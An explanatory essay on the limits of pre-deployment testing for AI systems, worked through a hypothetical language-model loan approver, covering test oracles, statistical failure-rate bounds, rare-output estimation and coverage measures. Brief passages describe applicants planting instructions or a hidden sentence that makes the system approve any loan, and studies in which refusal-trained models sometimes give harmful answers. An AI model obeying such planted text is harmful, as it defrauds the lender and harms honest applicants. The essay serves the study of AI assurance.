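# Whether pre-deployment testing can assure that an AI system is free of bias, vulnerabilities and degradation

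## What testing, assurance and "free of" mean

Pre-deployment testing means running an artificial intelligence (AI) system on selected inputs before its release and judging the outputs. The company that built the system usually does this, and sometimes an outside auditor does. The customer who buys the system, the regulator who lets it onto the market and the people whose cases it handles then rely on the result. Many of them want a promise that the system is "free of" some defect, such as bias against groups of people, vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit, or degradation, meaning a decline in performance after release. Whether passed tests can support such a promise depends on how a pass is determined and on exactly what is promised.

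A hypothetical lender plans to use a system built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The system will read each loan application, including the applicant's explanations and attached documents, and recommend approval or refusal. It will handle 1,000,000 applications a year. In testing before release, the lender has run it on 3,000 test applications and found no failures.

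That result means nothing until the lender has defined a failure. Here, a failure is any application on which the system violates one of the lender's three written requirements. The recommendation must agree with the lender's credit policy, given the facts in the file. It must not rest on facts that are absent from the file. The system must not follow instructions that an applicant has planted in the text. Approving someone whose debts exceed the policy's ceiling is a failure, and so is refusing someone who meets every condition. On borderline files the policy allows either answer, so neither is a failure. It is also not a failure if an approved borrower later loses a job and defaults, because the policy allows for that risk.

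In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) use a similar case, a bank that hands loan approval to an AI agent. They warn that such an agent can carry security, compliance and functional risks into the bank's other processes.

### How a test reaches its verdict

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) describes every test as having four parts: an input, the system under test, the output, and a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is correct. Its example is a small function that reports whether a year is a leap year. A tester enters 1900 and the function returns "false". To judge that answer correct, the tester must already know that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The first three parts are usually easy to set up, but the oracle is hard.

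*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden's work of 1978. It also distinguishes two flaws an oracle can have. An unsound oracle accepts some incorrect behaviour, while an incomplete one rejects some correct behaviour. Unsoundness is the dangerous flaw for the lender. If ten of the 3,000 recommendations broke the credit policy and the checkers missed all ten, the test report would still show zero failures.

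With ordinary software, the oracle can often draw on a written specification. Engineers first write requirements, which describe what the system should achieve in the world, then specifications, which define how the system and its parts must behave, and finally the code. A trained model has no such specification. Nobody writes down a rule for how it weighs an irregular income. Instead, training adjusts a very large number of numerical parameters until the outputs on example data look right. The lender's credit policy is a requirement on results, and it may not cover a freelancer whose income doubled last year.

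Some developers publish long documents on how their models should behave. These are specifications of a sort, but they are written in everyday language and share its defects. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, broke OpenAI's public Model Spec into 405 rules and used a language model to search for pairs that no response could satisfy together. The search produced 13 candidates, five of which the researchers confirmed by hand. In one of the five, a rule requires the model to leave alone any part of a text that the user did not ask it to change, and another requires that code meant for use should run. The two rules conflict when a user submits code with a syntax error and asks only for explanatory comments and a code-only reply.

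Even where the rules are consistent, judges interpret them differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three leading models the full Model Spec and asked each whether particular responses complied with it. Any two of the models agreed only about 70% of the time. The researchers designed the scenarios to force a choice between competing values, so agreement on routine requests is probably higher, but testers most need a specification for the hard cases.

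The lender therefore has to get its oracle elsewhere. The most natural source is a set of cases with known answers, though *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a magazine column on testing software that contains language models, notes that labelled answers rarely scale. Experienced loan officers could decide all 3,000 test applications by hand, at some expense. The lender could instead treat its past decisions as the right answers, which is cheaper but makes every past mistake part of the standard. A partial substitute is metamorphic testing, which compares two related runs and needs no known answer. For example, if the tester reorders the attached documents, the recommendation should stay the same. This method only detects inconsistency, so a system that is consistently wrong can still pass.

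A second language model can also act as the judge. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which language models wrote or served as oracles for software, and just over half of those oracles reached their verdicts without a specification. They advise asking what one would cite to defend a verdict. If the judge model checks each recommendation against the credit policy, the lender can cite that policy. If it relies on what it learned in training about creditworthy people, the lender has very little to cite, and the judge might well share the blind spots of the system it is judging.

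Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same application can produce different outputs on different runs. Huo and colleagues describe correctness in such systems as "distributional rather than point-valued", and point out that a test may pass once and fail the next time with no change to the system. If the lender ran each test once, it saw only one of the possible outputs for each of 3,000 applications.

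### Assurance, verification and validation

Test results are evidence, and they provide assurance only if they justify confidence that failures will stay below a stated bound. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in safety-critical computing, call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not exhibit certain harmful behaviours, or will do so only very rarely. They want "rarely" quantified, for instance as no more than once in a million uses. Assurance is the process of justifying such a claim, so that believing it is rational and later experience will very probably bear it out.

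The size of the bound matters a great deal. At a million applications a year, a lender can expect up to 1,000 failures if the loan system fails at most once in a thousand applications, but only about one if it fails at most once in a million. If a supplier offers "assurance" without giving a figure, nobody can check the claim.

Assurance also has a looser meaning. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, uses the word to mean supplying evidence, often through an independent third party, that a system deserves trust. This approach is modelled on financial auditing, and the evidence may cover how an organisation manages its system as well as how the system performs. Such an audit can be useful, but a lender could pass it without knowing whether to expect one wrong recommendation a year or a thousand.

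Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it meets the needs of its intended use. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies both as kinds of evaluation, and testing as one of several evaluation methods. These definitions are not settled. The institute was still inviting comments on them in August 2026, when it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

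For the lender, verification means checking recommendations against the credit policy. Validation means checking whether a system that follows the policy does what the lender needs, which is to lend to people who will repay and to treat applicants lawfully. If the policy counts only salaried income, the system could apply it perfectly and still turn away thousands of solvent self-employed people. It would pass every test against the policy because the mistake is in the policy itself. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate but validation cannot, because it depends on people having understood the world in which the system will work.

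### What passing can and cannot prove

The best-known statement about the limits of testing comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1969) that tests serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He argued this from the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, roughly 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life, but its owner needs all of them to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones will come up.

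"This system never fails" is a claim about every possible input, so a single failure refutes it. Each passed test confirms the claim only for the input tested, so testing can prove it only by covering every possible input.

The lender's 3,000 tests fall far short of that. If an application consisted of only 20 yes-or-no questions, there would be 1,048,576 possible applications, and the tests would cover fewer than 0.3% of them. Real applications contain free text, so there are too many possible applications to count. And because outputs vary between runs, even testing every possible application once would not prove the claim.

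Dijkstra made the same remark in October 1969 at a NATO conference near Rome, where the American computer scientist Alan Perlis took a different view. *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970), the conference proceedings, records Perlis as saying that a number of well-studied test cases would exhaust the problem, and that the hard part was finding the right ones. For some programs this is reasonable. If a line of code refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, anyone reading the code can see that a few tests on either side of 40% stand in for all the rest.

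Dijkstra's own remedy was closer to this than the slogan suggests. *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (Dijkstra, 1970) proposes studying a program's internal structure until one can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must. Both men relied on someone being able to read the program. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that the understanding this requires is currently infeasible for systems produced by machine learning, so nobody can look inside the loan model, find the line about 40%, and conclude that three tests cover it.

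Dijkstra's remark rules out proving by sampling that a system never fails. The claim made in assurance is that the system rarely fails, and a run of passed tests can support that claim statistically if certain conditions hold. Bloomfield and Rushby list several: testers must draw the cases at random from the mix that the system will meet in use, the oracle must be correct, there must be enough tests, and the future must resemble the past.

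### Three promises with different logic

"Free of bias", "free of vulnerabilities" and "free of degradation" look like three versions of one promise. They are claims of different kinds.

Bias here means a difference in average outcomes between groups. A system is "free of bias" if it approves borderline applicants with comparable files at the same rate in each group or, more realistically, if the gap is smaller than a stated tolerance. Suppose it approves 60% of one group and 45% of another. The gap is 15 percentage points, but every recommendation passes because the policy permits either answer on a borderline file. A single approval or refusal therefore cannot show whether the system is biased. Testers have to compare the groups, which requires knowing who belongs to each, having enough cases from each, and deciding beforehand which average to compare and how large a gap to tolerate. That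 last choice is partly a matter of judgement. CDEI gives fairness as its example of something that mathematical methods cannot formally guarantee.

A system is "free of vulnerabilities" only if no input an attacker could choose makes it do what the attacker wants. Dijkstra's logic therefore applies in full, and averages are irrelevant. Suppose one odd sentence, hidden in an attached document, makes the loan system approve anything. Honest applicants will practically never write that sentence, so it adds almost nothing to the failure rate in ordinary use, and 3,000 ordinary test applications will almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who discovers it can use it every day. The evidence must therefore come from people or programs that deliberately search for such inputs, or from a mathematical proof that covers every input. Huo and colleagues note that hostile inputs are hard to construct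 systematically. They also cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests addressed security, performance, privacy and similar requirements.

"Free of degradation" means that the system will perform about as well in every month after release as it did on the day of the tests. No test before release can observe those months. The claim can be true on release day and become false later without anyone changing the system, for instance if a recession changes who applies for loans and what their bank statements look like. NIST describes evaluation results in general as time-bound, and AI systems as especially exposed, because a change in their surroundings can upset the statistical patterns on which a model relies. Tests can supply a starting figure for later comparison. To rely on that figure after release, the lender needs reasons to think that conditions will hold,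 and new measurements to find out whether they did.

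## What a run of passed tests says about the failure rate

A system's failure rate is the probability that a single use of it ends in failure. The lender doesn't know its loan system's failure rate, but it can work out which rates would make its test results unlikely. A system that failed on one application in ten would almost never pass 3,000 tests in a row, while one that failed on one in a million would nearly always do so. The lender needs to find the highest rate between these two that its test results don't rule out.

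### The 3/n bound

Call the failure rate p and the number of tests n. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so if the tests are independent of each other, all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The lender looks for the value of p at which that probability has sunk to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test, so statisticians call 3/n an upper bound at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence the bound is 4.6/n.

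For the lender, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000, so the system could pass every test and still fail up to 1,000 times a year. The true number may be much lower, but these tests cannot show that.

The 95% describes how well the rule works over repeated use. Of all the systems that fail more often than once in 1,000 uses, at most 5% would pass all 3,000 tests. The chance that this particular system is below the bound also depends on how plausible a low failure rate was before the tests, so it need not be 95%.

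The calculation is valid only if the lender draws its test applications at random from the operational profile, which is the mix of situations the system meets in real use and how often each occurs. The tests must also be independent. Running 3,000 different applications once each satisfies this, even though the system's outputs vary between runs, because each test draws both an application and an output at random. The tests would not be independent if the lender ran 300 applications ten times each, because runs on the same application tend to pass or fail together.

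The required number of tests grows in proportion as the target rate falls:

| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Failures a year at that rate | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (10^-3) | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in a million (10^-6) | 1 | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in a billion (10^-9) | 0.001 | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

Engineers already use this arithmetic. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the international safety standard IEC 61508. For a band of failure probabilities that starts at 1 in 1,000, the table gives 3,000 failure-free uses as the number needed for 95% confidence and 4,600 for 99%.

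The last column of the table above comes from the probability of seeing at most one failure, (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1), which falls to 5% when p is about 4.7/n. If one of the lender's 3,000 tests had failed, the bound would have risen to nearly 1,600 failures a year. Bringing it back to 1,000 would take about 4,700 tests in total, with no second failure, and the lender would have to choose that number in advance. If it extended the test only after seeing a failure, a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would get two chances to pass, and its chance of acceptance would rise from 5% to about 7.6%.

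In practice the lender would probably try to repair the fault, which would produce a different system. Daniels and Tudor hold that after any change the count must start again from zero, unless someone can justify keeping the earlier results. A repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it fixes. This is a particular concern with a language model, where retraining to correct one kind of answer can alter many others.

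### When the oracle misses failures

The bound also assumes that the checkers recognise every failure. If they notice only a share s of failures, a test reveals one with probability sp, so n clean results limit sp to 3/n and the bound on p weakens to 3/(sn). With 3,000 clean results, the lender's bound rises from 1,000 failures a year to 1,250 if the checkers catch 80% of failures, and to 2,000 if they catch half.

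The lender has to know s to use this formula. It could estimate s by mixing recommendations it knows to be wrong into the checkers' pile and counting how many they catch, although planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones. An average value of s can also hide a kind of failure that the checkers never notice. If they always overlook income the system has counted twice, s is zero for that failure, and no number of passed tests will put a limit on its rate.

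### Why very low rates are out of reach

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied this kind of reasoning to aircraft control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, they calculated that engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

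Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could remove bugs one at a time and extrapolate from the improvement. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six rounds of repair. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Frequent bugs show up first, so each later one takes longer to find.

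They did find an exception: a system that receives inputs slowly, but that engineers can test quickly, may need only a feasible amount of testing. The loan system is an example, because it takes a year to receive a million applications, but computers could run a million test applications much faster. The lender's difficulty is judging the results. If a loan officer needs ten minutes per file, checking 3 million files takes 500,000 hours, or roughly 280 years of full-time work.

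The lender could have a second language model check the outputs, but it would then need to know how reliable that model's judgments are. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes a similar shift in conventional software. Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt has moved to whether the test equipment and the oracle are trustworthy. If the lender knew that its judge model caught half of the failures of every kind, it could make up for the misses by doubling the number of tests, but it would still need good evidence for that figure.

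The earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem through Bayesian inference. This method starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, called a prior, and revises it as evidence arrives. Littlewood and Strigini chose a prior meant to represent almost complete ignorance. If a system has then run for a time t0 without failure, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failure is

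t0 / (t0 + t)

When t equals t0, this probability is one half, so a thousand failure-free hours give only even odds of another thousand. A system that fails about once in a thousand hours can easily get through the first thousand, and it is then quite likely to fail in the next.

The same formula is approximately right if we count applications instead of hours. The lender's 3,000 passes correspond to about one day of business, so the chance of no failures the next day is about 50%. The chance of no failures for a whole year is 3,000/1,003,000, or about 0.3%.

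Littlewood and Strigini concede that one can argue over how to represent ignorance, but reply that no way of representing it closes the gap of several orders of magnitude between what testing can show and what critical systems require. Their later article explains that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect. It corrects a common misreading by other writers, who had credited them with a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 uses.

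### What prior confidence adds

The odds are even when the assessor knows nothing else. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers of critical systems usually know much more, because they have examined the requirements, design and code. That work can justify confidence that a system has few or no faults, and a modest number of passed tests can then support a much stronger claim about the failure rate.

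It is hard to put such confidence into numbers without claiming too much, because hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for instance "I am 95% sure that this system has no faults", and then calculates the least favourable result across all priors that fit the statement. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the general solution.

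Suppose that the lender is 95% sure that its system is fault-free. After 3,000 passes, it wants to know the chance that the next 30,000 applications will also go through without a failure. The remaining 5% of its belief falls on some unknown failure rate p. The probability of passing the first 3,000 is then

0.95 + 0.05 × (1 − p)^3,000

and the probability of passing all 33,000 is

0.95 + 0.05 × (1 − p)^33,000

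Dividing the second by the first gives the chance the lender wants. This chance depends on p and is lowest when p is about 1 in 12,300. A system with that failure rate has a 78% chance of passing 3,000 tests, but only a 9% chance of getting through the following 30,000 uses. Even then, the lender's figure is 0.953/0.989, or about 96%. Under Littlewood and Strigini's ignorance prior, it was 9%.

Most of the 96% comes from the prior. The lender could already claim 95% before any tests, so the 3,000 passes added little more than one percentage point. For the next million applications the guaranteed figure is 95.1%, so the tests add almost nothing. The method lets the lender correctly combine test results with the evidence behind the prior, but it cannot supply that prior evidence.

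That first kind is hard to obtain for a trained model, because Bloomfield and Rushby's 95% comes from understanding how a system works, and nobody yet has that understanding of a trained model. "No faults" is also a very strong claim, since it covers every possible application on every run. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, accept such a claim as possible for a simple reactor protection system but reject it for self-driving cars, because the software relies on imperfect machine learning.

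The lender could instead rely on a weaker belief, such as 95% confidence that the system fails at most once in 100,000 uses. The same calculation then guarantees only about a 71% chance of processing the next 30,000 applications without a failure, and even that belief would need evidence other than the 3,000 tests.

### Building confidence from early use

Where a strong prior does exist, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest building assurance of very low failure rates in stages, which they call bootstrapping. An aircraft type may need assurance for a billion hours over its lifetime, but its first few aircraft might fly only 100,000 hours in the first year. With the tenfold gain from conservative Bayesian inference, 10,000 hours of testing can justify that first year. If the year passes without a failure, the experience helps justify the next year, when more aircraft are in service.

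On the same plan, the lender would use its 3,000 tests to justify using the model on the first 30,000 applications, about eleven days of business. The resulting 33,000 successes would justify using it on the next 330,000, or four months. The lender would have to check real recommendations as carefully as test results throughout, and if the model or the applicants changed, the earlier successes would no longer justify further use.

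Bloomfield and Rushby report that Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping that rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it where there is justified confidence beforehand. Koopman also points out that early users bear more risk. In the lender's case, each stage has the same guaranteed 96% chance of passing without a failure, but the first stage spreads the remaining risk over 30,000 applicants and the second over 330,000. By this estimate, each early applicant faces about ten times the risk of a later one.

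Bloomfield and Rushby answer that this is ethically sound if the risk is tolerable from the first day and only falls afterwards. That is reasonable for aircraft, where the prior comes from years of engineering analysis. But Koopman's first objection applies to a lender that has only its 3,000 tests, because its early applicants are in effect test subjects.

### Tests that pass or fail together

Daniels and Tudor challenge the assumption behind all these calculations that the failure probability stays the same from one use to the next. They imagine a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run, so it passes 65,535 times in a row and is then certain to fail. Another program, which mishandles 29 February, runs for 35,040 hours without a failure if it starts on 1 March 2016, then fails on the next leap day.

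Neither example rules out using statistics for the loan system. If the system keeps nothing from one application to the next, it has no counter to overflow. Dates are a more realistic danger, because test files that all come from one month are less independent than they look and cannot reveal a fault that depends on the time of year.

Salako and Zhao work out how doubt about whether tests are independent affects confidence in the failure rate. The unknowns in their model are the overall probability of failure and the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. The tests are independent if these probabilities are equal. If the second is larger, failures cluster, with long runs of passed tests between them.

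In one of their examples, an assessor starts out 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. Every passed test raises confidence if the assessor assumes the tests are independent. If the assessor allows some chance of clustering, confidence rises at first and then declines, even though no test has failed.

Even a good system with a small failure rate should eventually fail a test. When an extremely long run contains no failures, clustering in the test results becomes the more likely explanation, and an unreliable system can also produce long runs of passes. For example, the test cases may have been unusually easy, or the oracle, which decides whether each test passed, may be missing failures.

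The decline does not happen if the assessor starts with some confidence that the system is free of faults, because a fault-free system would pass every test. Even then, with 70% initial confidence in a fault-free system and a 10% suspicion of clustering, Salako and Zhao's formula limits the assessor's confidence to about 87.5%, however long the test runs. In some of their scenarios, an assessor is more confident after a few scattered failures than after none, because scattered failures are evidence against clustering.

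### Estimating rare outputs of language models

The methods so far treat the system as a black box, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs. A tester with white-box access can also see and alter the model's internals. A language model computes a probability for each piece of text it might write next, and this tester can use those probabilities to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

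Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured how much an ordinary test misses. They gave 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark to five small open models that their makers had trained to refuse. They added nothing to the requests to get around this training. They collected one standard answer to each request, then 10,000 randomly sampled answers. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

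With one answer per request, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with few answers per request, but did worse with more than about 1,000.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and it still misses anything much rarer than 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity. They sample k answers from this copy and correct for the alteration:

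estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

Here x is a sampled answer, p(x) is its probability under the original model, q(x) is its probability under the altered copy, and h(x) is 1 if the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all k answers. Suppose 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and each of the 50 is 1,000 times more likely under the altered copy than under the original. Each harmful answer then adds 0.001 to the sum, so the sum is 0.05 and the estimate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000.

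The method largely matched the results of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But it needs access to the model's internals, and any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the estimate. The estimate can also be too low if the altered copy seldom produces a type of harmful answer that the original produces.

Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability went from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. If the loan system is equally sensitive, the lender learns little about an application from thousands of runs on a similar one in different words, so it also needs to test many different applications.

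Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small sample of inputs to try to predict the worst case among many more. For each query in a test set of 100 to 1,000, they calculate the probability that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. From these probabilities they forecast the highest one among, say, 90,000 queries. For the lender, this means forecasting the system's chance of failing on whichever of the month's applications it is most likely to get wrong.

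The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then look at S, the share of queries that exceed a given score. For a wide class of distributions, log S falls along a nearly straight line at the highest scores:

log S = a × score + b

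They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend the line to the score that only one query in 90,000 should exceed. They convert this score back into a probability to get the forecast.

They tested this on Anthropic models, with questions meant to draw out instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. Across all sizes of test set, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, it was that close 86% of the time. Some forecasts were far off, and 34% were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a system look safer than it is.

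Comparisons of such methods should therefore take into account how serious an underestimate is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) proposes a scoring rule with an adjustable setting for how much worse an underestimate counts than an overestimate. Some estimators return exactly zero for very rare events, which makes common scoring rules that use logarithms or ratios break down. The proposed rule gives such an estimate a large but finite penalty.

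Parulekar and Liu compared several methods on three very small language models with one to four layers. They calculated the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, from more than 4 billion random inputs. When errors in both directions counted about equally, their own estimator came first on two of the models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, an older method did better because it tended to overestimate. A lender worried about missed failures might sensibly prefer the older method, although neither has been tested comparably on a model large enough to read loan applications.

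All of these methods, from the 3/n bound to the forecasts, assume that the test inputs come from the operational profile. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not study what happens when it fails. Angell and colleagues used a fixed set of harmful requests, so their percentages do not show how often ordinary users would meet a harmful answer. For the lender, the assumption matters more than any refinement of the formulas. Suppose that all 3,000 test files came from salaried employees, while one real applicant in ten is self-employed. The tests would then put no limit on failures among the self-employed, who would submit about 10,000 of the 100,000 applications a year.

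## Which situations the tests cover

The lender could match its tests to the operational profile by drawing 3,000 files at random from last year's applications. If a tenth of last year's applicants were self-employed, about a tenth of those in the test cases will be too, without anyone planning for it. If staff write the test applications themselves, the mix of applicants depends on which cases they think of.

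A random sample from the archive still misses some situations, because the archive holds only what people submitted under the old process. If the new system also accepts applications from mobile phones, it may receive photographs of crumpled payslips unlike anything in the archive. The lender can't sample these, and its staff will have a test for them only if someone thinks to write one.

Other situations are in the archive but are so rare that a random sample contains few or none of them. Something that occurs in one application in 10,000 happens about 100 times a year, yet a random draw of 3,000 files has a 74% chance of missing it. The lender can deliberately test more of these cases and then weight the results by how rare they are. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 has income in a foreign currency. A random draw would contain about three of them. If the lender instead tests 300 and finds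 six failures, the failure rate in this group is 2%. The group adds 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 in 100,000, to the overall failure rate, which is about 20 failures a year.

*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the Norwegian certification company DNV, describes an automated way to choose tests for vehicles and robots. A statistical model uses the results of early tests to estimate where safe behaviour turns into failure. Importance sampling then concentrates many of the remaining tests on that region, while the rest still follow ordinary use. In trials on a car's cruise control and a small drone, this gave tighter limits on the failure probability than random testing. DNV stresses that the result holds only if the test set-up is realistic and the assumed operational profile is right.

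Tests can also leave out parts of the system. Suppose the lender's testers gave the model a complete file each time and read its recommendation. In use, the system might look up credit records, retrieve the current credit policy from a document store, question the applicant over several messages and save notes. It could retrieve last year's policy, or apply a note about one applicant to another. Because the testers supplied the credit records themselves, their 3,000 passes would not show whether the lookup works.

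Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that a system can pass tests of single exchanges and still fail over a long conversation, or after it has stored something misleading in its memory. They recommend testing whole interactions. Their paper is a perspective article, so it doesn't measure how common these failures are.

### Coverage inside the program

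Programmers have long measured code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. Aviation uses a stricter version, in which tests must produce every outcome of every decision and show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. For the rule "refuse if debts exceed 40% of income and there is no guarantor", three tests are enough: one applicant who meets both conditions, one with lower debts and no guarantor, and one with high debts and a guarantor. According to NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, meeting this standard typically takes 85% to 90% or more of a software development budget.

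Code coverage would reveal little about a trained network. The code that runs a language model mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and nearly the same lines run for every application. A single test could therefore cover almost all of the code. Whether the model approves or refuses an application depends on its parameters, which code coverage does not measure.

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as an alternative. This is the percentage of a network's neurons, the small calculating units that make it up, whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. If 900 of 1,000 neurons exceed it, coverage is 90%.

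The share of neurons a test set covers depends heavily on the network and on the threshold for counting a neuron as covered. In *DeepXplore*'s experiments, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks. Yet *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all neurons. It also reports that unusual failures can remain even at 100% coverage.

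Raising neuron coverage also doesn't reliably reveal more errors. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) used a method that could raise coverage to generate 2,095 sets of altered images for eight networks. They then checked whether sets with higher coverage caused more errors. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one.

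Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several such measures on language models in *Antidote or Placebo?*. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise. The measures were better at detecting variety, rising with the diversity of the test set in 26 of 33 set-ups. Ren and colleagues call them "largely a placebo" for revealing errors. One likely reason is that a network's answer depends on many neurons acting together, while the simplest measures check neurons one at a time.

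### Combinations of input factors

Testers can measure coverage of the inputs instead. They list the factors that describe an application, give each factor a few values, and count which combinations the tests contain. Four factors with three values each give 81 combinations (3^4), and the lender could easily test them all. Each additional three-value factor triples the number.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number by covering only a few factors at a time. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* justifies this with studies of ordinary software, in which most failures depended on one or two factors and almost none on more than six. Testers build a covering array, a list of tests that includes every combination of values for any two factors, or for any three or more if they can afford it. For pairs of the lender's four factors, nine tests are enough:

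| Test | Income | Documents | Debts | Applicant's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Salary | Digital | Far below ceiling | None |
| 2 | Salary | Scanned | Just below ceiling | Short |
| 3 | Salary | Photographed | Above ceiling | Long |
| 4 | Self-employed | Digital | Just below ceiling | Long |
| 5 | Self-employed | Scanned | Above ceiling | None |
| 6 | Self-employed | Photographed | Far below ceiling | Short |
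| 7 | Pension | Digital | Above ceiling | Short |
| 8 | Pension | Scanned | Far below ceiling | Long |
| 9 | Pension | Photographed | Just below ceiling | None |

Any two columns contain all nine possible pairs of values. No shorter list could do this, because each test contains only one pair from any two columns. If the system always fails on scanned documents from self-employed people, test 5 will reveal it.

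Suppose the system fails only when a self-employed applicant sends scanned documents and has debts just below the ceiling. Tests 2, 4 and 5 each contain two of these three values, but no test contains all three, so it passes all nine. The table includes only 36 of the 108 possible three-factor combinations.

A covering array includes combinations no matter how rarely they occur in real life, which makes it useful for finding rare failures. For the same reason, its results can't be used to estimate the failure rate, and the 3/n bound doesn't apply to them, so the lender also needs a random sample.

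The array also depends on how the testers describe an application. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that testers must divide continuous factors into a limited set of values. If they divide debt into three bands, they could easily miss a fault that occurs only when debt is between 39.9% and 40% of income. If nobody lists a factor, such as a name spelled differently in two documents, the array does not cover it.

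It is also uncertain whether the rule about small numbers of factors holds for trained models. *TestifAI* (2026) describes it as an assumption of the method. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested the method directly on models that answer questions about images. They combined five kinds of image change, such as blur, with five kinds of text change, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. They ran all 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions on four models.

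On Alibaba's two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of the questions that passed every single-change test failed at least one test that combined two changes. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions failed, so an average score would have hidden the problem. Covering arrays of 25 tests, which included every pair of values for the kinds and strengths of change, found only 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions. The 25 tests with both changes at full strength found 65% to 68%. The best method, which chose tests that other models had often failed, found about 80%.

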